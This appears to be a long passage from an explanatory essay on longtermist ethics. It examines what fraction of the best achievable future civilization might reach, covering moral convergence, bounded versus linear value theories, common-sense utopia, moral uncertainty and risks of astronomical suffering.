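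Forethought also considers whether altruists could gain control by being more patient. People who care about future strangers as much as themselves have more reason to save, and perhaps to have more children, so over many generations they might come to own most of the world. But people can also be patient because they selfishly want to live a very long time or because they hold a mistaken ideology. And if people settle the most important questions within decades of advanced AI, altruists will not have had time to accumulate that much wealth.

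### Why neither view of ethics guarantees convergence

Forethought accepts that people are more likely to converge on the same ethical views if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. But realists disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to learn what is wrong, and they might even commit their resources irrevocably to their present aims before hearing the arguments. Otherwise, everyone could accept the correct theory and carry on as before, like people who agree that they ought to donate more and never do. A realist can therefore be sure that future people will know the truth about ethics and still expect them to waste most of the universe.

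Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral facts, and many of them think that what is good for a person is whatever that person would want after ideal reflection. This brings morality much closer to what people already care about, so motivation is less of a problem. But "ideal reflection" can mean many things. People have to decide how to resolve conflicts between their intuitions, how much to value a theory's simplicity over its plausibility, and how far from their present views they are willing to go. If there were one correct way to do this, it would be the kind of objective standard that anti-realists reject. Forethought sees little reason to expect that people who each choose their own way would reach the same result, and thinks that shared human preferences are far too weak to produce it.

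### When only some people converge

It seems quite likely that some people would come to want the best future while others would not, which MacAskill and Assadi think is a serious problem for Dichotomy. Different groups might divide up space, or a single owner might spend part of a fortune on the best cause and the rest on hobbies. On a linear view, if 30% of resources go to the best use and the rest produce almost nothing, the future is worth about 0.3, an intermediate value that should have almost no probability if Dichotomy is true.

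Uncertainty about Dichotomy also tends to make middling futures more likely. Someone who gives equal credence to a two-peaked distribution and to one spread evenly from zero to one must put substantial probability on the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick, because the worlds where Dichotomy is true could dominate the average if the best futures would be vastly better in them. They see no convincing reason to think the best futures would be vastly better if the wide basin exists. Moral realism could be such a reason if it both guaranteed the basin and raised the stakes, but a civilization could miss the good even if realism is true.

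The optimistic view therefore needs more than a good chance that many people would come to value the right things. In the same linear example, reaching Soares's 95% would require putting about 95% of all resources to the best use. The people who want that would have to control nearly everything or persuade the other owners to trade away their shares.

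## The view that a free and abundant world is already close to the best

Many people's idea of a good future is a peaceful, comfortable world where everyone can live as they choose. If that world is nearly as good as the best achievable future, worth 0.8, say, civilization could reach a mostly-great future without agreeing about ethics, and people who want the best future would not have to own or buy most of the universe. F could be high even if nobody tried to bring about the best outcome.

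### Common-sense utopia and the gamble

Forethought's common-sense utopia is a detailed example of such a future. A hundred billion happy and free people live in peace, and they can live on Earth or beyond it and choose from many groups and cultures. Science and technology keep advancing without endangering anyone, and people have reversed the destruction of the environment. In the online discussion that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill described a similar society that never leaves the solar system and ends in about five billion years, after the Sun's red giant phase.

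In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi consider trading a guarantee of this world for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance that humanity soon dies out painlessly. Their common-sense intuition is that no possible future is good enough to justify the trade. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a short summary of Forethought's argument, describes a gamble with much better odds, in which humanity has a 10% chance of reaching the best possible future and otherwise dies out after a few centuries. Intuition still strongly favors common-sense utopia, though the summary argues that this intuition is mistaken.

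On the scale of gambles that defines F, refusing the 0.1% chance implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001. Someone could find that gamble appalling and still think that common-sense utopia is worth only 0.05. Refusing the 10% chance implies a value above 0.1. To call common-sense utopia mostly great, a person must also refuse a coin toss between extinction and the best feasible future, and to score it at 0.8, they must refuse even a 79% chance of the best.

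### The liberal case

Forethought calls the view that common-sense utopia is at least mostly great "easygoing liberalism". People who hold it know that many moral views demand more. They care that people get to live the lives they want, and don't much mind what those lives are. On this view, little else has to go right once people have the wealth and freedom to live as they choose.

In Tremlett's discussion, Lukas Gloor also defended common-sense utopia, appealing to the interests of people who already exist. He argued that many of them have goals that don't take many resources, and that this world would give them most of what they want for themselves and their loved ones. He accepted that other things may matter too, but did not want them to outweigh existing people's interests entirely.

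This is a good reason for people alive today to want common-sense utopia. It is weaker evidence about the score, which also depends on people who would exist only in some other future. Individual freedom does not determine how many people there should be. If value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, the ideal might be an enormous number of people who are each somewhat less well off. On a critical-level view, only wellbeing above some positive level counts in a population's favor, and any shortfall counts against it, so the ideal might be a smaller population living much better lives. The hundred billion people could all be delighted with their society even if its population size were badly wrong on one of these views.

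Some people would also reject the liberal standard itself. On conservative and religious views, wealth and technology might keep eroding traditional or spiritual ways of life, even if everyone were free to keep them.

### The same world on a linear view

On a linear view, where value increases in proportion to a civilization's size, a small society falls far short of the best feasible future however good it is. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of that future's value, and common-sense utopia is smaller still. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so a society around one of them would achieve roughly 10⁻²² of the value, even if it used its star perfectly.

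By the scale's definition, a guaranteed common-sense utopia would then be no better than a gamble with a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around every star and extinction otherwise. MacAskill called this "wild" in Tremlett's discussion and said it seemed to him the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism.

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of a vast enough prize outweigh a guarantee of something very good. The game theorist Robert Aumann made a related argument about individual choice, which *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes. If there were no limit to how good an outcome could be for someone, then however small the probability, some prize would be so good that a rational person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. Aumann found this very unreasonable and concluded that utility must have a limit.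 The same paper notes that one can avoid this conclusion by treating the long and happy life as infinitely better than losing the gamble. But that violates the continuity condition, so a person who would refuse the trade at any odds short of certainty cannot give common-sense utopia a score.

Someone with a linear view can still refuse these gambles by adopting a rule against staking everyone's future on a long shot. Moorhouse and MacAskill make this point but still think there is something intuitively wrong with valuing the long shot so highly. The problem also arises with larger probabilities. MacAskill considered a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia 20 times the size, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view, that gamble is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 common-sense utopias, twice as much as a guaranteed one, but he thought choosing it was problematic.

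A liberal could try to answer the linear view by making the utopia bigger. One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* proposed filling the universe with computers that run minds, each in its own fantasy realm. This would answer the objection that the utopia is too small, but such a universe could still score low if the best uses of matter and energy are far better than the ones people would freely choose.

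Linear views fit a strong intuition about choices that involve no risk. Given a choice between one common-sense utopia for certain and 10²² of them for certain, most people would probably say that the second is enormously better. Someone who scores a single utopia at 0.8 out of a maximum of 1 has to say that the second is at most a quarter better, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Tyler John, another participant in the discussion, thought it would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars" that 10¹² people are great but any more add nothing. MacAskill finds both kinds of view problematic and thinks that no theory avoids every unacceptable conclusion.

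### Where the ceiling has to be

For common-sense utopia to score high, value must have a ceiling, and MacAskill and Assadi give a general form for one. They add up everyone's wellbeing and pass the total through a function f that always rises but never exceeds some limit. As an illustration, count goodness in units of one common-sense utopia and let

f(x) = 1 − 0.2ˣ.

One utopia is then worth 0.8, two are worth 0.96 and three are worth 0.992. All the remaining galaxies together can add less than 0.01.

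The result depends on the ceiling being low. If it took a billion times as much goodness to get equally close to the limit, one common-sense utopia would score less than two billionths, and the view would be almost linear over that range. But if the ceiling were so low that the world was already close to it, a long future would have little to add, and the usual argument for prioritizing the long-term future would fail. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that the ceiling has to lie within a fairly narrow range.

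The effect of a ceiling also depends on what it applies to. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe tends to act like a linear view, because humanity adds little to a huge total and a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight.

That argument works for many curves but not all. With the function above, goodness elsewhere in the universe shrinks everything humanity could add by the same factor, so one utopia still scores 0.8 compared with filling every galaxy. But the function also makes losses enormous. Against a large background of goodness elsewhere, a human future as bad as ten common-sense utopias are good would score 1 − 5¹⁰, or nearly −10 million, which few people who find the liberal view attractive would accept.

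The other option is to apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. This also avoids an odd feature of most universe-wide ceilings, which is that the best thing to do today can depend on how happy ancient societies were or how distant aliens are doing. But it has a serious problem of its own. Suppose that the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of goodness, with equal probability, and that humanity has two options:

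- Option A adds 1 unit in either case, so the universe ends up with 1 or 11.
- Option B adds 12 units if the rest contains 0 and removes 8 if it contains 10, so the universe ends up with 12 or 2.

B gives the universe an even chance of 2 or 12, which is plainly better than A's even chance of 1 or 11. But A ranks higher if the value of humanity's own contribution has a ceiling and a matching floor. B's gain of 12 then counts for about 1 and its loss of 8 for about −1, so B averages about 0, while A is worth 0.8. The view therefore violates stochastic dominance. Forethought treats this as a major problem, and it is uncomfortable for anyone who says they care about how good the universe is.

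### Counting good and bad things

A liberal who accepts this cost must still decide how to count suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods. In separate counting, good and bad things each pass through the function on their own, and the view subtracts one result from the other. In joint counting, the bad things come off the good things first, and only the balance passes through the function. If g is the quantity of good and b the quantity of bad, and the two are treated symmetrically, then:

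- separate counting: value = f(g) − f(b)
- joint counting: value = f(g − b)

They compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and none of bad. With the function above, joint counting puts the first slightly ahead, because its balance of 9 is closer to the ceiling than the second's balance of 5. Separate counting gives the first future f(10) − f(1) ≈ 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the second almost 1.

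The gap matters most for a large civilization. Suppose that people settle all 10²² star systems and turn every one into a common-sense utopia except for a single system, which is as bad as each of the others is good. The good systems together count for almost exactly 1 and the bad one for 0.8, so on separate counting this civilization scores 0.2, much worse than one happy solar system with nothing else anywhere. One system in 10²² is the same proportion as about four millionths of a cent out of today's world wealth of about $400 trillion. The result doesn't depend much on this example. If common-sense utopia is worth more than half of the maximum, an equal amount of bad anywhere in the cosmos is enough to keep the future below 0.5. If misery matters more than happiness, as many people think, an even smaller amount would be enough.

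Separate counting penalizes a civilization much less if it stays small. A little suffering in one solar system lowers the score only slightly, so a civilization that never left its own could still do well. But Forethought thinks that survivors are likely to settle other star systems, and a civilization that large would have to eliminate almost everything bad in it to do well.

Joint counting removes this difficulty. The balance in the example is still about 10²² units of good, so the score is almost exactly 1. Forethought accepts that this kind of bounded view, and no other, is probably easygoing, but objects that it has a "scale-tipping" problem. Suppose it takes N units of good to outweigh one unit of bad. A million galaxies of bad things and N million galaxies of good things then cancel out, so the future is exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star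 raises the score from 0 to 0.8. It seems strange that such a tiny change could turn a worthless future into a mostly-great one.

Defenders can reply that a future this delicately balanced will almost certainly never happen, but a less exotic case is harder for them to dismiss. If good and bad count equally, a civilization that turned 60% of its star systems into utopias and the other 40% into places of misery would score nearly 1 on joint counting. Someone drawn to the liberal view because they want everyone to be free and happy could hardly call that future close to the best.

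Both methods also raise the question of whether badness has a limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "Infernotopia" in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. They consider a technology that might end it painlessly but would otherwise make it ten times as large. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. If badness has a limit as close as the limit on goodness in the illustration, a chance just above 20% would be enough, because the larger Infernotopia would count as only slightly worse than the original.

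That seems callous. Dropping the lower limit on value while keeping the upper one would avoid the problem, but then a very small chance of a future of vast suffering could outweigh everything good that survival could bring. The view might then favor human extinction, which would be an odd result for a theory that people adopted to defend a pleasant future.

### A ceiling on each kind of life

MacAskill has since worked with the philosopher Christian Tarsney on a different kind of limit. Under the theory in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), lives of nearly the same kind can add only so much value. A second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first, but after enough near-copies, another adds very little. The best futures therefore contain a lot of wellbeing spread over many different kinds of life. The theory is partly meant to avoid the conclusion, which Forethought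 attributes to almost all existing theories, that the ideal universe would consist of a single blissful experience repeated across endless galaxies.

MacAskill thinks this approach also helps with fanaticism. But he thinks it counts against the liberal view, even though free people tend to live in many different ways. Even a highly varied population of joyful people could miss most of the possible value if they all lived recognizably human lives, because that would leave out everything AI or alien-like minds could experience. So common-sense utopia can still score low on a view whose limits make fanatical gambles less attractive.

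One objection to the theory, from Elliott Thornley, is that making a uniform world more varied can mean making somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better. MacAskill answers that most people would not want their life to consist of its best moment repeated forever, and that the same preference can apply to a universe. This comparison will persuade only people who already think of a population as something like one long life.

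### Averaging across moral theories

Many people will be unsure which of these views is right. They could take an average, and Forethought works through an example in which a person gives one-third credence to each of three views:

| Future | No ceiling or floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling but no floor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
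| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The 0.0001 stands in for any very small number. Common-sense utopia averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.533, which makes it mostly great. A person could be one-third confident in a linear view and still prefer common-sense utopia to a coin toss for the best feasible future.

But the table assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Each view determines only the ratios between the numbers in its own column, so multiplying all of them by 10,000 would leave the view unchanged but give it far more influence on the average.

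Forethought also describes setting the scale by comparing the views in pairs. The first and third views both count suffering without limit, so it is natural to suppose that the worst feasible future is equally bad on both, which means multiplying the first column by 10,000. The second and third views agree about every future better than extinction, so their numbers stay the same. Common-sense utopia then scores 1, 0.8 and 0.8, an average of about 0.87. The best feasible future scores 10,000, 1 and 1, an average of 3,334. As a fraction of the best, common-sense utopia falls from 0.533 to 0.00026, although the person's confidence in each view has not changed.

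The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The last two columns here apply the numbers above, with the best and worst feasible futures standing for eutopia and dystopia:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia | Average, first scale | Average, paired scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
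| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 0.53 | 167 |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% | −333 | 1,667 |

On the first scale the ambitious option is far worse than extinction, and on the paired scale it is about ten times as good as the cautious one. A third method, which gives every view the same spread of values over possible outcomes, rates the cautious option slightly higher. The 10% chance of dystopia causes much of the difference between these results. If that chance were added to extinction instead, the ambitious option would score 0.7 on the first scale and rank above the cautious option there too.

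Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because it depends on the size of the universe. Someone who used it in the 1920s would have had to cut the influence of linear views by a factor of more than a billion after learning how much larger the reachable universe was. They find that absurd, and think the fairer methods give linear views more influence over choices between good futures. They mention one possible objection to this. Before looking at the actual world, someone with a linear view would care most about possible worlds where far more value is achievable, so perhaps linear views should have little influence in this one.

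Giving linear views more influence brings back the problem that led people to put a ceiling on value. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) contains a proof that choosing by a credence-weighted average lets one theory dominate the rest if the values it assigns are large enough. A person who thinks linear views are very probably false could end up acting as if they were true. The paper also examines using the median verdict instead, which prevents a theory with less than half of the credence from dominating in this way. In the example, the median score of common-sense utopia is 0.8 on both scales, and the cautious option wins on both. But the median ignores how bad an option is according to a minority view, and the score would fall to almost zero if a person's credence in the linear view rose from a third to just over half.

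MacAskill and Assadi note that philosophers disagree about how to compare theories, and even about whether such comparisons are meaningful. The two figures are therefore equally weak support, 0.533 for the liberal view and 0.00026 for the pessimistic one.

### Whether the intuition is better evidence than the theories

A defender of common-sense utopia can deny that any of these theories settles the question. Nearly everyone agrees that swapping a wonderful world for near-certain extinction would be terrible, while the arguments about ceilings and scales are long and unfamiliar, and any step in them could be wrong. If a theory implies that the swap is good, we may have more reason to doubt the theory than to accept that conclusion.

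The theories also depend on intuitions. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the saturation view because MacAskill openly fitted its map of possible lives to moral judgments he and his collaborators already held. Much of the case against common-sense utopia rests on intuitions too. People reject joint counting because scale-tipping seems strange, and reject a floor because it seems callous. If those reactions count as evidence, so does the reaction to the gamble. Every known theory of population ethics conflicts with some judgment that seems obvious, so the liberal view can't be dismissed just for having such conflicts.

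One reason to distrust this intuition is that people respond poorly to large numbers. In surveys, the amount they would pay for a charitable project often barely changes with how much the project would achieve. If they can't feel the difference between a thousand victims and a million, their reaction to 10²² star systems may be very weak evidence of how much those systems matter.

Forethought offers another explanation, which is that people get used to improvements. Someone may believe that one change would make their life almost ideal, then get it and still find a lot to improve. Common-sense utopia might likewise seem nearly perfect to us, while its inhabitants might see how much better things could be. This is a fair warning, but their dissatisfaction would not prove that they were missing most of what is valuable.

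People may also refuse the gamble for reasons unrelated to the value of the outcomes, such as concern for their families or the belief that it is wrong to risk everyone's life without permission. The version in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* partly controls for this, because extinction comes only after a few hundred years, when almost everyone alive today would be dead anyway. Common-sense utopia still seems the better choice, which suggests that self-interest is not the whole explanation. A cleaner test would be to ask people which prospect they hope for when nobody has to choose, and their answers might be less one-sided.

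Even modest trust in the intuition is a serious problem for a strictly linear view, on which common-sense utopia scores about 10⁻²² and the 0.1% gamble is better by a factor of 10¹⁹. The intuition is much weaker evidence that a free and abundant world is close to the best. To support that conclusion, people would have to be nearly as sure about refusing a coin toss as they are about refusing a one-in-a-thousand chance, and hardly anyone is that sure about the coin toss.

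## The view that the future may be worth nothing or less

Common-sense utopia is attractive partly because it contains so little suffering. Some writers expect a civilization that settles other stars to create far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. They think its future could be no better than extinction, or worse, which would make F zero or negative.

### Fraction and sign

Whether a civilization's total value is positive is a separate question from how much of the achievable value it keeps, and a single figure for F can hide the difference. For example, one forecast might be that every future is worth 0.05, and another that half of all futures are worth 1 and half are worth −0.9. F is 0.05 in both, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = 0.05.

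If bad things get twice the weight and the good futures contain nothing bad, the steady forecast still gives 0.05. In the split forecast, the value of the terrible futures goes from −0.9 to −1.8, and the average falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.8) = −0.4. Two people who accept the split forecast could therefore disagree about whether survival is good on average, just because they weigh bad things differently.

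A future can also contain an enormous amount of suffering and still score close to 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. If each unhappy life cancels out one happy life, the loss is negligible. The total is negative only if an unhappy life outweighs more than ten billion happy ones, which some people believe about the very worst lives.

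### Where so much suffering could come from

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, describes several ways space settlement could multiply suffering even if humans stay in control. Some people would like to bring life to barren planets, but this would spread suffering, because most wild animals are small and die painful deaths soon after birth. Scientists with vast computing power might simulate evolution on millions of imaginary worlds, and rival AIs might simulate wars in enough detail for the simulated soldiers to feel pain. Large AI systems might also rely on huge numbers of simple learning programs that resemble the pain processes in animal brains. Tomasik calls these "suffering subroutines" and fears that their owners would keep running them because they are useful.

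All of this could happen without cruelty, but some people might also mistreat digital minds deliberately. *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, by Jacy Anthis, lists possible motives, including entertainment, revenge, religion and sadism. A cruel ruler could do this on a vast scale, and parties to a conflict might threaten to torture beings that their rivals care about.

Tomasik doubts that a kind civilization would relieve enough suffering to offset what it added, even if every planet within reach had suffering wild animals and our descendants were committed to helping them. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilization that captured most of the rest could run vastly more minds than the planet ever had animals. If there were a billion times as many minds as animals, the average mind would have to suffer a billion times less than the average animal just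 to keep total suffering the same.

Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate covers only suffering, not happiness. A future with a million times as much happiness as suffering would still count toward the 70% if it had more suffering than there would have been without space settlement. So someone could accept the estimate, or even raise it to 100%, and still put F at 0.5.

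Magnus Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, argues that the futures with the most sentient beings will probably be ones in which technology has reached its physical limits. He thinks such futures are perhaps more than 10% likely, and that computing could reach its limits within about 250 years if it keeps improving at the current rate. Better technology helps with almost any goal, so Vinding expects advanced civilizations to have similar machines but possibly very different values and institutions. His argument is a good reason to take these futures seriously, but it does not establish whether they would be good or bad, since the same machines could run happy or miserable minds.

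### How much suffering counts

Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Anthis traces the idea to Epicurus and Schopenhauer and names Vinding among its recent defenders. On the strongest versions, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Almost any civilization that fills galaxies will contain some extreme suffering, so these versions imply that almost all such futures are worse than an empty universe, even if nearly everyone in them is happy.

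Such a view violates the continuity condition, so people who hold it cannot score the future on Forethought's scale. The scale can also fail for someone who gives happiness no weight at all. For that person, a future can be better than extinction only if it prevents suffering that would otherwise have occurred. If fewer than one future in ten thousand does that, even a best feasible future is no better than extinction, and the value of other futures cannot be expressed as a fraction of its value.

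Some philosophers doubt that human survival is good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life, and Todd May, who thinks the torment humans inflict on animals is a reason to take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable. Derek Parfit leaned toward thinking the future would be worthwhile, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. Mogensen adds that digital minds, which would be easy to copy and could be very unlike us, might make the future as a whole extremely good or extremely bad.

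People with no special concern for suffering can still be unsure whether the future's value is positive or negative, because it is hard to weigh different kinds of animal against each other. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled a future in which a civilization like ours spreads through space and takes animals with it. The total value was positive when they weighted each creature by its neuron count, but negative when they used the square root of that count.

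An insect with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth of a human under the first weighting but a thousandth under the second, so its suffering matters a thousand times more under the second. This has a large effect on the result because Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. They had little confidence in several of the model's other assumptions, and changing those could reverse the sign of the result again.

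Anthis tried a broader method, scoring about twenty kinds of argument by how strongly each one suggests that human expansion would be good or bad. When he combined the scores in different ways, and also used other people's scores, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. It was almost never highly positive. These percentages are how often the calculation gave each result, not the probabilities of good and bad futures, and Anthis warns readers to be very skeptical of all such estimates.

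### Why people who mean well might matter most

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, describes two ways the future could go well. In one, people whose lives matter morally look after their own interests and bargain with one another until they have a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people with altruistic values use their influence to create a good world. The first doesn't help beings with nothing to bargain with, such as animals and many digital minds, so their prospects depend mostly on the second.

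Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a more detailed case for the second. What future people will want for others could be roughly the same as what we would want after ideal reflection, unrelated to it, or directly opposed to it. They think the first two are both likely but direct opposition is not, because there are many things to care about and few of them are the exact opposite of what we value. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have no particular objection to happy people.

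Brauner and Grosse-Holz then consider minds that people create specifically to feel as much joy or agony as possible. A mind designed for work has feelings only as a side effect, so a purpose-built mind might produce far more happiness or misery from the same resources. These minds could therefore make up most of the future's value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people to create many more joyful minds than miserable ones.

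Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a civilization spends 1% of its resources on blissful minds, 0.01% on agonized ones and the rest on workers who are slightly unhappy. If the blissful and agonized minds have feelings 1,000 times as strong as a worker's for the same resources, the balance per unit of resources is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.0001 × 1,000 − 0.9899 × 1 ≈ 8.9, so the bliss outweighs all the unhappiness. But if their feelings are only 50 times as strong, the balance is about −0.5.

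The argument therefore depends on how strong these purpose-built feelings could be and how badly off the workers would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that workers might be better off than animals. Evolution would tend to favor pain that is stronger than pleasure, since a fatal injury does an animal far more harm than any single meal does it good. Pleasure also has to fade, or the animal would never stop eating. The designers of digital minds would not face those pressures, and could probably remove most of the suffering without losing much productivity.

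Ensuring that digital workers have good lives would take at least some concern for them, and factory farming is a discouraging precedent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that most people would prefer animals to be happy if all else were equal. People who own digital minds could likewise prefer them to be happy without making their lives any better.

A further objection is that good things may be harder to produce than bad ones, which Anthis calls the complexity asymmetry. On an objective-list view, a galaxy of beings in mindless bliss would achieve little, but a galaxy of beings in agony would be a catastrophe because of the pain alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who accepts Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great. The stricter their standard for what counts as good, the less good there is to weigh against the suffering, unless their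 standard for what counts as bad is equally strict.

It is also unclear how much influence altruists will have. Christiano has argued that their patience would give them an advantage. Tomasik accepts the logic but would be surprised if humane values, which have only mild control over the world now, had much more later. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, concludes that too many unknown factors will shape the future for anyone to assign precise probabilities in a principled way. If that is right, F has no single value, and its sign may be indeterminate too.

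Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that space settlement has positive expected value on most views in which only welfare matters, though not on an overwhelming majority of them, and negative expected value only on views that give suffering considerably more weight. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues replied with reasons why preventing extinction could be bad in expectation. In *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about whether to prioritize survival or a better future, one participant called the value of the future positive, "but not robustly so". That seems fair, because there is good evidence that few people want suffering for its own sake, but the claim that deliberate good will outweigh careless harm is mostly a guess about minds that don't exist yet.

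### Whether later generations could stop

People who are unsure about the sign may want humanity to survive so that wiser descendants can decide. If space settlement turned out to be a mistake, they could stop, whereas extinction is permanent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that this option has some value but think the value is small, and they explain why with a made-up example. There is an even chance that careful reflection would lead us to a suffering-focused view, and an even chance that good people rather than indifferent ones will control the future. Space settlement then has these values:

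| What we would believe after reflection | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Suppose future people could cancel the settlement if it would be bad. Only good people would do so, which would change the −10 to 0 and raise the average to −1.25. The −100 would remain, because the people in charge in that case don't care.

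*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that if civilization is on course to create suffering on an astronomical scale, something has already gone wrong with the people or institutions that were supposed to prevent it. Anthis adds that there may be no easy way to turn back once self-copying probes are on their way to other galaxies.

In another calculation, however, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed a 90% chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and found that the option to stop was worth 0.07. That would be enough to make a slightly negative future positive.

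### What would happen without humanity

If humans died out, another species on Earth might eventually build a civilization, or aliens might settle the galaxies that humans would have settled. Forethought puts the chance of alien settlement at perhaps one half. The usual comparison with extinction leaves out these possibilities and assumes that the universe would stay empty. Someone who expects a bad human future might still want humanity to survive if the alternative would be worse.

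Tomasik tests this with simple numbers. Suppose that, counting only suffering, settlement by humane people has a value of −0.5 and settlement by aliens a value of −1. Human settlement is then better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But humane people might lose control to a rogue AI or to ruthless competitors, who would do as badly as the aliens. If the chance of that is 50%, human settlement averages −0.75, and the chance of aliens has to be above 75%. Forethought's estimate of the chance of aliens is lower than that. But if alien settlement were worth −2 and the human average stayed at −0.75, a 50% chance of aliens would be enough to make human survival better.

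Aliens can also make human survival less valuable to an optimist. Forethought considers a case where humans and aliens use resources equally well and would split whatever both could reach. Suppose the human future would be worth 0.1 in an otherwise empty universe, and aliens would use half of the resources if we were gone. Human survival then displaces aliens who would have produced 0.025, so it adds only 0.075. If the aliens would have produced more than 0.2 with those resources, displacing half of that would lose more than the 0.1 humans produce, and human survival would make the universe worse even if every human life were happy.

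Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest one more reason for pessimists to want humanity to survive. The universe may already be full of suffering that our descendants could discover and relieve, perhaps even in basic physical processes. Tomasik gives about a 10% chance of concluding, after enough reflection, that suffering is that widespread. Vinding is more doubtful, arguing that particles, cells and electrical signals can't be enough to produce suffering, because people born unable to feel pain have the same kinds in their brains as everyone else. Suffering on other inhabited planets is less speculative, but nobody has found an inhabited planet other than Earth.

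### A positive total can still be tiny

Someone can expect the future to be better than nothing and still expect it to fall far short of the best achievable one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that their conclusion doesn't depend on most futures being good. They expect the good futures to contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, because people in the good ones would be trying to create value, while people in most of the bad ones would be pursuing something irrelevant. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think it quite possible that most future people will care about irrelevant things, in which case most of the achievable value would be lost.

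Suppose there is a 2% chance of a best feasible future and a 98% chance of a slightly bad one worth −0.001. F is then 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.019, which is positive but very small. It would not take much to make F negative, since the bad futures would only have to average below about −0.02. If the chance of a best feasible future were 50%, the others would have to average below −1. So people who expect to lose most of the achievable value have more reason to worry that F is negative. But −0.02 is still an immense amount of suffering. On a linear view, it is as bad as using one-fiftieth of the reachable galaxies ideally would be good.

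Forethought's two-factor model, in which expected value is roughly S × F, assumes that F is positive, and the accompanying examples use values of F from 0.01 to 0.5. Models that calculate F by multiplying scores between zero and one make the same assumption less visibly, since the product can't be negative. If F is negative, increasing the chance of survival lowers expected value. With F at −0.1, for example, raising S from 80% to 90% changes the expected value from −0.08 to −0.09. Raising F is still worthwhile, since an increase from −0.1 to zero with S at 80% would gain 0.08.

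This doesn't mean that pessimists should try to bring about extinction, and the suffering-focused writers here advise against it. Tomasik expects that other people would settle space anyway, and that trying to stop them would turn the public against anyone who worries about future suffering. He would rather offer a compromise in which those who want to settle space do so but agree not to spread wildlife or run simulations full of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that efforts to prevent extinction often also make wars and other disasters less likely. These efforts could therefore be worthwhile, and the claim in their article's title true, even if F were slightly negative.

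## Which future to measure against

F is a fraction, so it depends on both what is likely to happen and which future is used as the standard. Two people who agree about every likely outcome can still report very different values of F if one compares those outcomes with the best future that could plausibly happen and the other with the best that physics allows.

### Three possible standards

Forethought's standard, the 99.99th percentile, is demanding, but a civilization doesn't fall short of it just by missing a future it never had a realistic chance of reaching.

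A stricter standard is the most value physically possible. A given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation, and *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that current physics seems to allow only a finite number of ways to arrange everything within reach. So even on a linear view, achievable value has a maximum. If that maximum were 1,000 times the value of a best feasible future, someone who puts F at 0.07 by Forethought's standard would put it at 0.00007 by this one.

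The two standards differ significantly only if the chance of getting close to the maximum is one in ten thousand or less. Someone who agrees with Soares that fully aligned superintelligence would realize at least 95% of the future's potential, and who gives humanity even a 1% chance of building it, would get almost the same F from either standard.

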